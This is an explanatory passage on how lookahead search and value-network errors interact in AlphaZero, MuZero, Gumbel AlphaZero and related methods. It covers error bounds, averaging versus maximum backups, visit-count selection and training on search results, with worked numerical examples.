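*The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) starts its analysis from this inequality. Each further step of lookahead multiplies the bound by γ again, so after h steps the largest error is at most γʰε. If γ is 0.95 and ε is 0.1, ten steps lower the bound to about 0.06. With the same γ, halving the bound takes 14 steps, and cutting it to a tenth takes 45.

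If the search still overrates one action by 0.06 and underrates the best action by 0.06, it may choose the overrated action even if that action is up to 0.12 worse.

The lookahead also has to be complete, which takes a lot of computation. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, so there can be about 3.6 trillion sequences of ten actions. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) reduces the computation by listing each situation reachable within h steps only once and then working backwards from the last step. This helps a lot when many sequences lead to the same situations, but in the worst case the number of situations still grows exponentially with h.

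### Why the guarantee is empty in chess and Go

In chess and Go, a win counts the same whether it comes in ten turns or a hundred, so γ is 1. There are also no rewards before the end. Using the viewpoint of the player to move, one turn of lookahead becomes

TW(x) = max over a of [ −W(x′) ],

with the true result in place of W wherever the game is over. The same proof works, but the bound after h turns is now 1ʰε, which is just ε. Ten turns of exact lookahead may leave an error of 0.1 exactly as it was. This happens, for example, if the network overrates White by 0.1 in every unfinished position and no line reaches an ending.

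Setting γ to 0.95 in chess wouldn't solve the problem, because it would shrink the errors only by changing the program's objective so that distant results hardly count. A win 80 turns away would be worth less than 0.02, barely more than a draw.

The bound does guarantee that complete lookahead won't increase the largest error. Errors can still become more frequent, as in the earlier example, where one more turn of lookahead raised the error rate from 10% to 19%.

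A more useful bound looks only at the leaves where the search stopped:

error at the root ≤ largest error at any leaf.

The evaluation of a finished game has zero error. So when γ is 1, a guaranteed improvement has to come from leaves that the program can evaluate more accurately than the root, because the game is over, the position is simpler, or a threat is already on the board. The bound is still pessimistic, since one badly misjudged leaf makes it useless, even if that leaf is in a line that neither player would choose.

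### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas gives a more optimistic account in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), arguing that one step of lookahead amounts to one step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation. His claim is about how well the program plays, whereas the bounds above are about how accurate its estimates are.

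Newton's method solves a difficult equation by repeatedly solving easier ones. Starting from a guess, it replaces the curve in the equation with the straight line that touches it at that point, solves the straight-line version, and uses the answer as the next guess. Close to the solution, each new error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one, so a small error quickly becomes tiny.

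Lookahead is connected to Newton's method through the "max" in the Bellman equation. If a player's way of choosing actions is fixed, there is nothing to maximize, and the equation describes a straight line (or its equivalent in many dimensions). Its solution is the total reward that this way of playing actually earns. The full Bellman equation takes the highest of these lines at every point, which forms a curve. A player who looks one step ahead using the estimate W chooses the line that touches the curve at W. The player's actual performance is therefore the point that one step of Newton's method reaches from W.

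Bertsekas illustrates this with a simple control problem. In a version with easy numbers, an object is at distance x from its target. A push of u moves it to x + u, and the step costs x² + u². The lowest possible total cost from x is Kx², where K solves

K = 1 + K/(1 + K),

which gives K ≈ 1.618. Now suppose the evaluator has the wrong K. The player chooses the push that minimizes the cost of this step plus the evaluator's estimate of all later costs. The last two columns show the total that the player really pays, starting from a distance of 1.

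| Evaluator's K | Error in K | Real cost, one step of lookahead | Real cost, two steps of lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.38 | 1.667 | 1.619 |
| 2 | +0.38 | 1.625 | 1.618 |
| 1 | −0.62 | 1.667 | 1.619 |
| 0 | −1.62 | no limit | 1.667 |

In the first row, the evaluator's estimate is 85% too high, but the player's cost is only 3% above the minimum. The evaluator's error raises the cost only by changing the push. Here the player pushes the object 75% of the way to the target at each step instead of the ideal 62%, and the cost changes very little near the ideal push.

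The method fails in the last row. An evaluator with a K of 0 treats all future costs as zero, so the player never pushes, and the costs add up forever. This starting estimate is outside the region where Newton's method works, but a second step of lookahead moves it inside.

Bertsekas argues that only the first step of lookahead acts as the Newton step, so the program should compare all the immediate actions carefully. The later steps only improve the starting point for the Newton step and can be rougher. If the program still plays badly, it needs a better evaluator or a longer lookahead. He also thinks that how well such a program plays depends mainly on lookahead and only secondarily on training. That is hard to reconcile with an example in the same paper, a chess program that plays at grandmaster level with a single step of lookahead and a 270-million-parameter evaluator.

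Chang (2021), in *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes*, objects that the conditions are difficult to check. Newton's method needs a good starting point, but there is no general rule for finding one, and nobody can measure how far an estimate is from the true values when those values are unknown. A step of lookahead will improve both a stronger and a weaker player, but there is no known guarantee that the stronger player will still be stronger afterward.

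The account fits AlphaZero only loosely:

- **The opponent.** In a two-player game, one side maximizes and the other minimizes. The curve can then bend both ways, which Bertsekas acknowledges complicates the convergence of Newton's method.
- **Wins and losses.** In the control problem, a slightly wrong push costs slightly more. In chess, a small error in the evaluator usually costs nothing, until it changes the move and turns a draw into a loss.
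- **The first step.** Bertsekas criticizes Monte Carlo tree search for leaving out moves at the first step, where precision matters most. AlphaZero keeps every legal move, but one with a very low prior may still get no visits.

The distinction between a program's estimates and its play does carry over, because errors in the estimates don't harm its play if the best move still ranks first.

### MuZero: search without the rules

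Many practical problems don't come with exact rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the need for accurate simulators among the main constraints on reinforcement learning's successes. DeepMind built MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, to work without a simulator, so it is a good test of how much exact rules matter.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a program with three learned parts. The first turns the current board or screen into a *hidden state*, a large set of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third estimates the policy and value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's networks do from a position. Training adjusts all three so that, over five predicted steps, the policies,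 values and rewards match what the search and the real game produced, but it doesn't require a hidden state to record where the pieces are.

MuZero uses much the same tree search as AlphaZero, but inside the tree it has none of the exact rules:

- The learned model, and not the rules, produces each new position.
- The program filters out illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy network to give them low priors.
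- The search doesn't stop when a game ends. It can continue past checkmate, and training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result there.

The rules for some chess draws are harder to learn because they depend on earlier positions. MuZero therefore receives the last 100 board positions, while AlphaZero receives eight.

In theory, learned rules could do a lot of damage. Suppose that using the model for one step adds an error of up to δ to the value. Then

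new error ≤ γ · old error + δ.

With γ at 0.95 and an initial error of 0.1, lookahead improves this bound only if δ is below 0.005. If δ is 0.01, ten steps raise the bound from 0.1 to 0.14. With γ at 1, as in MuZero's board games, any inaccuracy in the model worsens the bound at every step.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, where MuZero used a smaller network for each evaluation. Both programs made 800 passes per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues also increased the thinking time in Go from about 0.1 seconds per move, the amount used in training, to 10 seconds. MuZero's strength rose along with that of AlphaZero, which had the exact rules.

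Extra search helped MuZero less in Atari games than in Go. MuZero trained with 50 passes per move, and its average score across 57 games rose only slightly up to about 100 passes, then levelled off and fell a little. It also played well with a single pass, which amounts to following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

MuZero plays Go at a superhuman level without exact rules inside its search. It still trains on games played and scored under the real rules, and a filter at the root of the search keeps it from playing illegal moves. Its strength shows that a model learned from such games can be accurate enough to replace the rules in the tree, at least in games as regular as Go and chess.

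### How accurate MuZero's model is

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained an extra network to turn the model's hidden states back into pictures. They used five small MuZero programs, for Go on a 9-by-9 board, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves and became blurry by about 20. The Atari pictures got worse faster, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the ball was missing even before the model had imagined any moves.

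The Gomoku tree contained positions that can't occur in a real game. In one line, MuZero placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, Black completed five in a row and then White did too, but MuZero still evaluated the position as a win for Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the real end. MuZero had in effect learned that a finished game keeps its result, so searching past the end did little harm.

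Guei and colleagues also compared values from imagined positions with values from the corresponding real positions. In Go, the differences grew with the number of imagined moves, but some imagined values were too high and others too low, so averaging over a line reduced the error. They conclude that planning corrects the model's errors, which holds for the errors that the imagined moves add. Their comparison can't detect a mistake that the network also makes about the real board.

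More search passes improved play in Go and Gomoku and left Pong at its near-perfect score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once searches reached thousands of passes, so the extra search was leading to worse choices. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether search was picking overrated actions or its predictions had just stopped matching the game.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) compared the learned model with the true one more directly, by running the same search with each. They trained many MuZero programs to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, or play Breakout. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value network and evaluated leaves by random play inside the model.

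They then also removed the policy network's guidance by giving every action the same prior. With the learned model, this unguided search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. In the pole task it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true model. When they restored the policy network's priors, search with the learned model improved on the raw policy in the pole and landing tasks, though by less than search with the true model did. In Breakout it never beat the raw policy.

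The explanation is that the priors keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is most reliable. He and colleagues found that the model's errors were smallest for sequences of actions that MuZero was likely to take and largest for unlikely ones, which makes sense because the model learned from MuZero's own games. In the pole task, a guided search explored lines with smaller prediction errors than an unguided search did.

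This protection has a drawback. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were bad at predicting how well the same program's later, stronger play would do. If a model's prediction for a better way of playing is too low, searching deeper in that model won't reveal the better play. Exact rules avoid this problem because they produce the right position after a strange move as reliably as after a normal one, although AlphaZero's value network may still evaluate that position wrongly.

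Deep, precise lookahead may matter less than MuZero's design suggests. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) varied MuZero's search across eight tasks, including 9-by-9 Go. Training with a search only two steps deep worked surprisingly well, even in Go. Such a short search rarely reaches the end of a game, so most of its benefit must come from comparing positions that are slightly easier to judge than the current one.

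### Proof checkers

The search for a mathematical proof can also have exact rules and endings. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, a position is the list of statements that still need proof, and a move is a step of reasoning. The checker rejects invalid steps, works out what remains after a valid one, and accepts the proof when nothing is left. A learned evaluator may guide the search by estimating which unfinished proofs are promising.

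A step can also split a problem into several cases, all of which need a proof. The hardest case is then like the opponent's best reply in chess, because the step fails if even one case can't be proved.

The big difference from a board game is that a proof search can return a proof only after the checker has accepted it. AlphaZero has to move when its time runs out, even if every number in its tree is an estimate. If the checker and its axioms are sound, an overrated line may waste all the available time, but it can't lead to an accepted proof of a false statement. Running out of time doesn't show whether the statement is true, since the statement may be false or the evaluator may have led the search away from a proof. The checker checks the proof only against the formal statement it receives, so a person still has to make sure that this statement expresses the intended claim.

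## How averaging and visit counts treat an overrated move

When the rules can't settle a position, AlphaZero relies on the value network's estimates, and the harm from an overrated leaf depends on how the program combines them. AlphaZero averages the values below each move and plays the move with the most visits. This makes it less vulnerable to the optimizer's curse than a program that simply headed for the highest-rated leaf.

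### Average or maximum

Chess programs traditionally give each position the value of its best move for the player to move, so the root's value comes from a single leaf. If the network overrates that leaf, the root's value is too high by the same amount. AlphaZero averages the evaluations instead. Because they range from −1 to 1, one leaf in an average of 500 can shift the result by at most 2/500, or 0.004.

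The average has a bias of its own, because it includes bad moves that nobody would play. Suppose a player has one move worth 0.3 and nine worth −0.5, and the network evaluates them all correctly. The maximum gives the correct value, 0.3. If the search visits every move equally often, the average is −0.42. It rises to 0.23 when the good move gets 91% of the visits. The maximum does worse than the average when the moves are about equal and the estimates are noisy, because the optimizer's curse inflates the maximum, while independent errors tend to cancel in the average.

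At the opponent's turns, the same bias makes a player's moves look too good. Suppose the opponent has ten replies to a move, one that wins at once and nine that lead to a draw. The move loses, so its true value is −1, but if the search divides its visits equally among the replies, its Q is −0.1, even though all ten evaluations are correct. The selection rule gradually fixes this by sending more visits to the winning reply. A program that used the value of the opponent's best reply instead of the average would register the loss as soon as it evaluated that reply.

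Rémi Coulom's 2006 paper *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* measured both biases in Crazy Stone, a program for 9-by-9 Go that evaluated leaves by playing random games to the end. Crazy Stone searched 1,500 positions with 524,288 passes each, and Coulom recorded the value that each method gave along the way. The error is the difference between a method's value after some number of passes and the program's best estimate after twice as many. Errors are in points on the Go board, and their typical size is given as the root-mean-square error.

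| Passes | Average: mean error | Average: typical size | Maximum: mean error | Maximum: typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.3 | 6.4 | +37.0 | 41.7 |
| 1,024 | −4.9 | 6.3 | +7.9 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | −0.6 | 2.2 | +1.5 | 2.8 |
| 65,536 | −0.5 | 2.0 | +0.2 | 1.8 |

After 128 passes, most moves have had only one or two random games, so the highest-scoring move is mostly the luckiest. The maximum is then 37 points too high on a board with only 81. The average is a little too low at every number of passes. The maximum becomes more accurate than the average somewhere between 33,000 and 66,000 passes. Crazy Stone settled on a mixture of the average and the value of the most visited move, which was at least as accurate as either method at every number of passes.

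These results probably overstate how well averaging works in AlphaZero. Random games from the same position have independent errors, whereas a value network tends to repeat its mistakes in similar positions. Coulom also compared each search with a longer search by the same program, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both searches make.

Later work has looked for something in between. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) proposes a *power mean*. It raises each move's value to a power p, averages the results in proportion to the visits, and takes the p-th root:

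value = ( Σ share of visits(a) · Q(a)ᵖ )^(1/p).

When p is 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. For three equally visited moves with values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, it is 0.50 when p is 1, 0.58 when p is 2 and 0.81 when p is 10. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) uses the same formula in searches where different sequences of moves can lead to the same stored position. The best p depends on how noisy the evaluations are, and a high p, like the maximum, gives too much weight to leaves whose evaluations are too high by chance.

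### Choosing by visits

Suppose the player to move can choose from three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network correctly evaluates every position after A at 0.50 and every position after B at 0.52. It evaluates the position right after C at 0.90, but C is worth 0.30. Let c be 1.25, and let untried moves start with a Q of 0.

Under the selection rule, the first 32 passes go to A (21) and B (11). Pass 33 is the first to visit C, and the evaluation is 0.90. A program that played the move with the highest Q would now play C based on one evaluation. AlphaZero would still play A, because it plays the move with the most visits. C needs 22 visits to overtake A, and it will get that many only if its Q stays high while the search examines the positions that follow.

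If the error is isolated, every later position below C scores 0.30. Passes 34 and 35 also go to C, and its Q falls to 0.60 and then 0.50. The search then returns to A and B until pass 41, when C's fourth visit lowers its Q to 0.45. After n visits its Q is 0.30 + 0.60/n, so the false 0.90 always raises the average, but soon by too little to matter.

If the error is shared, every position below C scores 0.90. C then gets every pass from the 33rd to beyond the 100th. It takes the lead in visits on pass 54, and by pass 100 it has 68 visits, all of which returned the same wrong value.

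Many errors are somewhere between these two, because the network keeps misjudging the position until some threat is on the board. If the first m evaluations below C are 0.90 and the rest are 0.30, the average drops below 0.50 only after more than 3m visits. The search therefore needs four visits to outweigh one wrong evaluation, but 901 to outweigh 300 of them, which is more than the 800 passes of a training search.

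In its matches, the original AlphaGo searched for longer before choosing if the move with the most visits was not the one with the highest Q. The extra search gives a recently discovered move time to gain visits if its Q stays high, but its Q will collapse only if the network evaluates the positions that follow it less favorably than before.

### What the visits approximate

The visits look like the product of a rule of thumb, but *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* shows that they follow a definite objective. Let y be a way of dividing the visits among the legal moves, so that y(a) is the share of move a and the shares add up to 1. Let q(a) be the move's Q. The search approximates the shares that maximize

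q·y − λ · KL(prior, y).

The first term, q·y, is the sum of q(a) · y(a) over all the moves. It is the average Q that a player would get by choosing moves at random in these proportions. The second term is a penalty for departing from the policy network's priors. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(prior, y) = Σ prior(a) · ln( prior(a) / y(a) ),

which is zero when the shares equal the priors. It grows without limit as the share of any move with a positive prior approaches zero, so the best y always leaves every such move something.

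The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If there are k legal moves and the position has had N visits so far,

λ = c · √N / (k + N),

where c is the constant in the selection rule. Once N is much larger than k, this is close to c/√N. A hundred times as many visits therefore cut the penalty to about a tenth, and the Qs increasingly decide the shares.

A little calculus connects this objective to the selection rule. If y(a) rises slightly, the objective changes at the rate

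q(a) + λ · prior(a) / y(a).

In an actual search, the share of a move with n(a) visits is (1 + n(a)) / (k + N), where the extra visit per move avoids dividing by zero. Putting this share and the formula for λ into the rate makes the factors of k + N cancel, which leaves

q(a) + c · prior(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

The selection rule gives the move exactly this score, so each pass goes to the move for which a larger share would raise the objective fastest.

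The match is approximate because a search can't make half a visit. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* proves that each pass goes to a move whose share is no greater than its ideal share. If the ideal shares stay fixed, then with k moves and N visits, no actual share is off by more than (k − 1)/(k + N), which is about two percentage points for three moves and 100 visits. But the Qs keep changing during a real search, which changes the ideal shares, and the actual shares can lag well behind.

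The ideal shares have a simple formula. At the maximum, the rate above must be the same for every move, since otherwise transferring a bit of share from one move to another would raise the objective. If α is this common rate, then

y(a) = λ · prior(a) / (α − q(a)),

with α just large enough for the shares to add up to 1. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, point out that α is a familiar quantity. It is the selection score that all the moves would have in common if the visits were divided ideally.

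A move's share is proportional to its prior and inversely proportional to the distance between its Q and α. As λ shrinks, α falls towards the highest Q, and the share of the move with that Q approaches 100%.

### How long the prior holds back an overestimate

The formula shows how much C's low prior protects against a shared error. The table uses the same three moves, with C's Q fixed at 0.90. The ideal shares are for a search that has all three Qs from the start. The last column is for a search that has to discover C, with the Q of untried moves set to 0 as before.

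| Visits | λ | Ideal share of A | Ideal share of B | Ideal share of C | Visits C actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.304 | 39% | 20% | 41% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.121 | 17% | 9% | 73% | 68 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 6% | 3% | 91% | about 910 |

C's share rises from 41% in the first row to 91% in the last only because λ falls. The search finds no new evidence for C between those rows, so a longer search puts more weight on the wrong move.

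A lower prior mainly delays the first visit. If C's prior were 0.001, the search would first try it after about 170,000 visits, which is far more than a training search makes but only a few seconds of match play. Once the search has found C's value of 0.90, a low prior hardly matters. If all the Q values were known from the start, C's ideal share of visits would pass one half at about 35 visits, even with a prior of 0.001.

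The prior can therefore only delay the effect of a persistent overestimate on the search. Evaluating later positions corrects an error confined to one position within a few visits, but not an error that the later evaluations share.

The form of the penalty makes some difference at the extremes. Reversing the divergence to KL(y, prior) makes the ideal shares follow the exponential formula from the discussion of plausible plans, so C's ideal share would be 29% at 10 visits but more than 99.9% at 1,000. AlphaZero's version reduces the shares of rival moves much more slowly. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one of which wins 60% of the time and the other 40%. The search never stops playing the worse machine, and that machine's share of the plays shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. They suspect that the exponential formula penalises the least favoured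 moves too heavily.

### Late discoveries

Playing the move with the most visits protects the program from overrated moves, but it also delays the switch to a move that really is better. If C really were worth 0.90, the search would have good evidence of it from pass 33, but the program would still play A if it had to move before pass 54. If the search finds the best move late enough, the program can't play it at all. Suppose a search has 800 passes, and a rival already has 400 visits when the search first tries the best move on pass 500. The best move can get at most 301 visits, so the program won't choose it.

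*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* lists two more drawbacks, which are most serious when the policy network learns from the visit shares. A search of five passes can only give a move a share that is a multiple of 20%, so it can't represent a preference of 7%. And a move with no visits has a share of zero, so training can't raise its prior, however good the move is.

The proposed remedy is to calculate the ideal shares directly from the Qs and use them in place of the visit shares. A program can do this when it chooses moves inside the tree, when it plays, and when it trains the policy network. In a scaled-down MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, the version with ideal shares did far better at five passes per move, but the two versions reached comparable scores from about 24 passes up. Most of the gain came from training the policy network on the ideal shares at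 five passes, and from using them inside the tree at 50, probably because positions deep in a tree have few visits even when the root has many.

Ideal shares also react faster to false discoveries. Right after pass 33, when C has had one evaluation of 0.90, its ideal share is 58%, but it has only 3% of the visits. If the error is isolated, the next two passes would correct it, but a search using ideal shares that stopped at this point would probably choose C. The formula uses Q but not the number of evaluations behind it, so it lacks the protection of requiring a move to keep its rating over many visits.

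### Gumbel AlphaZero

A small search can make the policy worse even if every value is correct. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player who picks at random according to the priors scores 0.2 on average. A search that visits only the two most probable moves and plays the better one always scores 0, because it never tries the third. A policy network trained to imitate this search learns to avoid the only good move. In its training games, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root so that it doesn't always examine the same moves, but the noise doesn't guarantee an improvement and can make an already perfect policy worse.

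Danihelka and colleagues redesigned the search at the root so that it improves the policy with any number of visits. Their program, Gumbel AlphaZero, chooses its move as follows.

1. For each legal move, it draws a random number g from the Gumbel distribution. One way is to take a random u between 0 and 1 and compute −ln(−ln u).
2. It adds g to the logarithm of the move's prior and keeps the m moves with the highest sums.
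3. It searches only these m moves and finds a Q for each.
4. It plays the move with the highest g + ln prior + σ(Q), where σ is any function that rises with Q.

Because the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each move has the highest sum in step 2 with a probability equal to its prior. The top move is therefore a random draw from the policy, and the policy alone would have played it. This move is always among the m that the search examines. Step 4 keeps the same random numbers, so another move can overtake it only by having a higher Q. The final move is worth at least as much as the policy's draw, whatever the random numbers are, so on average the search can't do worse than the policy.

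In the example with two visits, the search examines two moves, and 49% of the time the third move is one of them. If σ gives enough weight to Q, the program plays the third move whenever the search examines it, and the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

With more visits, the program uses *sequential halving*. For example, it can divide 200 visits into four rounds of 50. In the first round, it splits the visits equally among 16 moves, then drops the worse half and continues with eight, then four, then two. An overrated move can survive from round to round, but within a round it doesn't take visits from the other moves as it would in AlphaZero.

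The training target also doesn't penalize moves for being unvisited. These moves get the policy's average value in place of a Q, which counts neither for nor against them. The target is then proportional to prior · exp(σ(Q)), and Danihelka and colleagues prove that this improves the policy too.

The Gumbel method was tested in MuZero on 9-by-9 Go. Each program trained with a fixed number of passes per move, between 2 and 200, and played its test games with 800. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 passes or fewer, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full-size Go board and in chess, with 400 passes per move, the Gumbel version performed at least as well as the ordinary one. Its advantage is therefore mainly in small searches, where the ordinary version often overlooks good moves.

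### What the guarantee assumes

Danihelka and colleagues state that their guarantee holds when the search evaluates the moves correctly. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which extends the method to actions such as the force of a push, also assumes reliable value estimates and correct backups.

With imperfect values, the same proof shows only that the final move's *estimated* value is at least as high as that of a move drawn from the policy. As with exact lookahead, errors of up to ε can make the final move actually up to 2ε worse. This bound is useful when errors are small, but it leaves room for exploitation when there is a large shared error.

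The method also relies heavily on its estimates. In Go, Danihelka and colleagues used

σ(Q) = (50 + visits of the most visited move) · Q.

With three visits for the three moves above, Gumbel AlphaZero would try each move once. C has a Q of 0.90 and the next-highest is 0.52, so σ gives C a lead of about 19. The ln priors of A and C differ by only 1.8, and the random numbers almost never differ by enough to close the gap. Gumbel AlphaZero would therefore play C almost every time on the basis of one evaluation. AlphaZero would spend all three visits on A and play it. With a larger budget, the knockout would reveal that C is overrated if the error were isolated, but not if it were shared.

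Giving the value estimates (Qs) too much weight can hurt play. In the researchers' own tests on the Atari game Beam Rider, where the screen doesn't show everything that matters, the program did worse when they multiplied the Qs by a large factor, which made it nearly ignore the priors.

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, try to build this caution into the search. They start from a move's *advantage*, which is its Q minus the policy's average Q, and shrink it according to how unreliable it is:

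adjusted advantage = advantage · τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the error in this move's advantage, and τ is the typical size of true advantages. The new policy is proportional to prior · exp(adjusted advantage/β), where β controls how far the policy may move from the prior. The adjustment is close to Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, with a separate correction for each move. In the example, C's advantage is 0.35. If s equals τ, the formula halves it to about 0.18. If s is three times τ, the formula cuts it to 0.035, and C's low prior again has a noticeable effect on the new policy.

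Oren and colleagues tested the adjustment in Gumbel AlphaZero on chess and 9-by-9 Go, and in several programs for other tasks. It improved performance overall. They assume that errors are independent between moves and average to zero. In their own searches, a normal distribution with a different spread for each move described the errors reasonably well. But a shared error doesn't average to zero. If a program judged reliability by how much its evaluations vary, the evaluations after C would look highly reliable, because they would all be 0.90.

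### Optimized posterior policies

In January 2026 Frankston and Howard extended the use of the ideal shares in a method called RMCTS. Unlike AlphaZero, RMCTS builds the tree without using the Qs to decide where to search. It spends one of each position's visits on evaluating that position and divides the rest among the moves in proportion to the priors. It then works from the leaves back to the root. At each position it calculates the ideal shares, which Frankston and Howard call the *optimized posterior policy*, from the moves' Qs. It then averages the Qs, using those shares as weights, to get the position's value.

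In AlphaZero, visits determine both what the search examines and how much each result counts. The method separates the two. Frankston and Howard give a one-player example in which going left ends the game with a score of 1, and going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. With equal priors, half of the visits after going right end at −3, so a plain average would be −0.5 and the player would go left. With about 1,000 visits, the ideal shares give the −3 a weight of 0.4%. The value of going right is then 1.98, close to the maximum of 2 even though the visits were split equally, and the program goes right 98% of the time.

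The main benefit of RMCTS is speed. AlphaZero has to finish one pass before it can choose where the next should go, while RMCTS fixes all the visits in advance and can evaluate all positions at the same depth together. In the board game Othello, a search of 2,048 visits from one position took 14 milliseconds with RMCTS instead of 790.

RMCTS is slightly weaker than the ordinary search when both use the same number of visits. In 64 games of Othello with 256 visits per move, it lost by an average of 4.0 discs. When RMCTS used 512 visits, it won by 7.2 discs and still took less than a tenth of the time. In training, where the ordinary search can also process many games at once, networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in about a third of the time.

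Frankston and Howard think that RMCTS is weaker at equal visits because it can't direct its search towards promising moves. An overrated move therefore gets no extra visits that could expose the error. With a prior of 0.001, a move gets only one of 1,000 visits. If that visit returned 0.90 and the other moves were worth about 0.5, the move's ideal share at the root would be about 90%, with c at 1.25. In AlphaZero, a move would need hundreds of visits to reach such a share, and those visits would expose an isolated error. Frankston and Howard plan a version that searches the same position several times and gives more visits to moves that did well in earlier rounds.

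## Training the networks on the results of search

In the earlier example of a shared error, the search gave about 910 of 1,000 visits to a bad move because the value network overrated every position after it. More search with the same network wouldn't help, but training changes the network. If the program plays the bad move and loses, training lowers the network's estimates for the positions the game passed through, and the next search uses these better estimates.

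### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this kind of training *expert iteration*. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. One round goes like this:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself without searching, which supplies a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches each of these positions and records which moves it prefers.
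3. The apprentice learns to imitate those preferences.
4. The improved apprentice guides the next round's searches, which makes the expert stronger.

The search finds a good move for one position at a time, and the network trained on its results generalizes to positions that were never searched. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes this method as a form of *approximate policy iteration*, which alternates between estimating how well the current way of playing does and improving it. With search, each improvement looks several moves ahead instead of one.

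How much the network improves in each round of training depends on how much better the search plays than the network alone, and on how much of that difference the network learns. If the search no longer plays better than the network, the network stops improving.

Anthony and his co-authors tested the method on a 9-by-9 board in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain of stones. Their first expert was an ordinary tree search that evaluated leaves by random play, with 10,000 passes per move. After training on 400,000 of its moves, the network, without searching, won 87 of 162 games against it. When they used the network to guide the search, the guided version won 97% of its games against the original. The original search with twice as many passes would have won only 56%.

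In another comparison, one network was trained to predict the move the search chose, and a second to predict the share of visits the search gave each move. Both failed to predict the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger. If a search splits its visits 51 to 49 between two moves, training on the chosen move alone counts the other as simply wrong. Training on visit shares counts the two as nearly equal, so the network can prioritize accuracy in positions where the choice matters.

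With a value network added, the final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both made 10,000 passes per move. It still won 59% when MoHex made 100,000. Expert iteration also learned faster than REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts the network directly according to whether it won. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the network from learning plans that work only against its current opponent.

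### AlphaGo Zero's version

DeepMind developed AlphaGo Zero's training method independently, and it is very similar:

1. The program plays a game against itself, with a full search before every move.
2. For each position in the game, it stores the visit shares at the root, π.
3. When the game ends, it labels each position with the result, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
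4. It draws a random sample of positions from recent games and adjusts the network to reduce the loss defined below.
5. The new network guides the searches in the next games.

Anthony and colleagues' method differs from DeepMind's mainly in where the value network's labels come from. Playing whole games with a full search at every move would have taken more computation than Anthony and colleagues had, so they used the results of games that the apprentice played without search. DeepMind had about 100,000 times as much computation for training and could use the results of games played with search.

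If the network gives a position the value v and the moves the probabilities p, the loss is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · ln p(a) + ρ · Σ w².

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the value v. When the network cannot distinguish between many positions, the v that minimizes this term is the average of their results.

The second term measures how far the policy network's output p is from the visit shares π, and is smallest when the two are equal. In the five-pass search worked through by hand, the priors were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the visit shares were 40%, 60% and 0. These values give a second term of 0.93, which would fall to 0.67 if the network learned the shares exactly. The last term is a small penalty on the network's parameters w, weighted by ρ, which discourages the network from memorizing individual games.

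The policy target is each move's share of the search visits, which depends mostly on the value network's own estimates. An error shared by those estimates therefore passes straight into the policy target. The value target, which is the game's result under the rules, has to correct it.

### An overrated move goes through training

Take the three moves A, B and C again, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network rates the positions after them at 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90. This time, suppose C loses.

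An 800-pass search gives C about 90% of the visits. Since training games often pick moves in proportion to visits, about 90% of the games that reach this position continue with C, and the program loses them. Suppose a batch of games closes a fifth of the gap between C's estimated value and its true value of −1 if every game plays C, and proportionally less if fewer do. The table uses the formula for ideal visit shares, with c = 1.25, and holds everything else fixed.

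| Batch of games | Estimate for positions after C | Share of games that play C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 36% |
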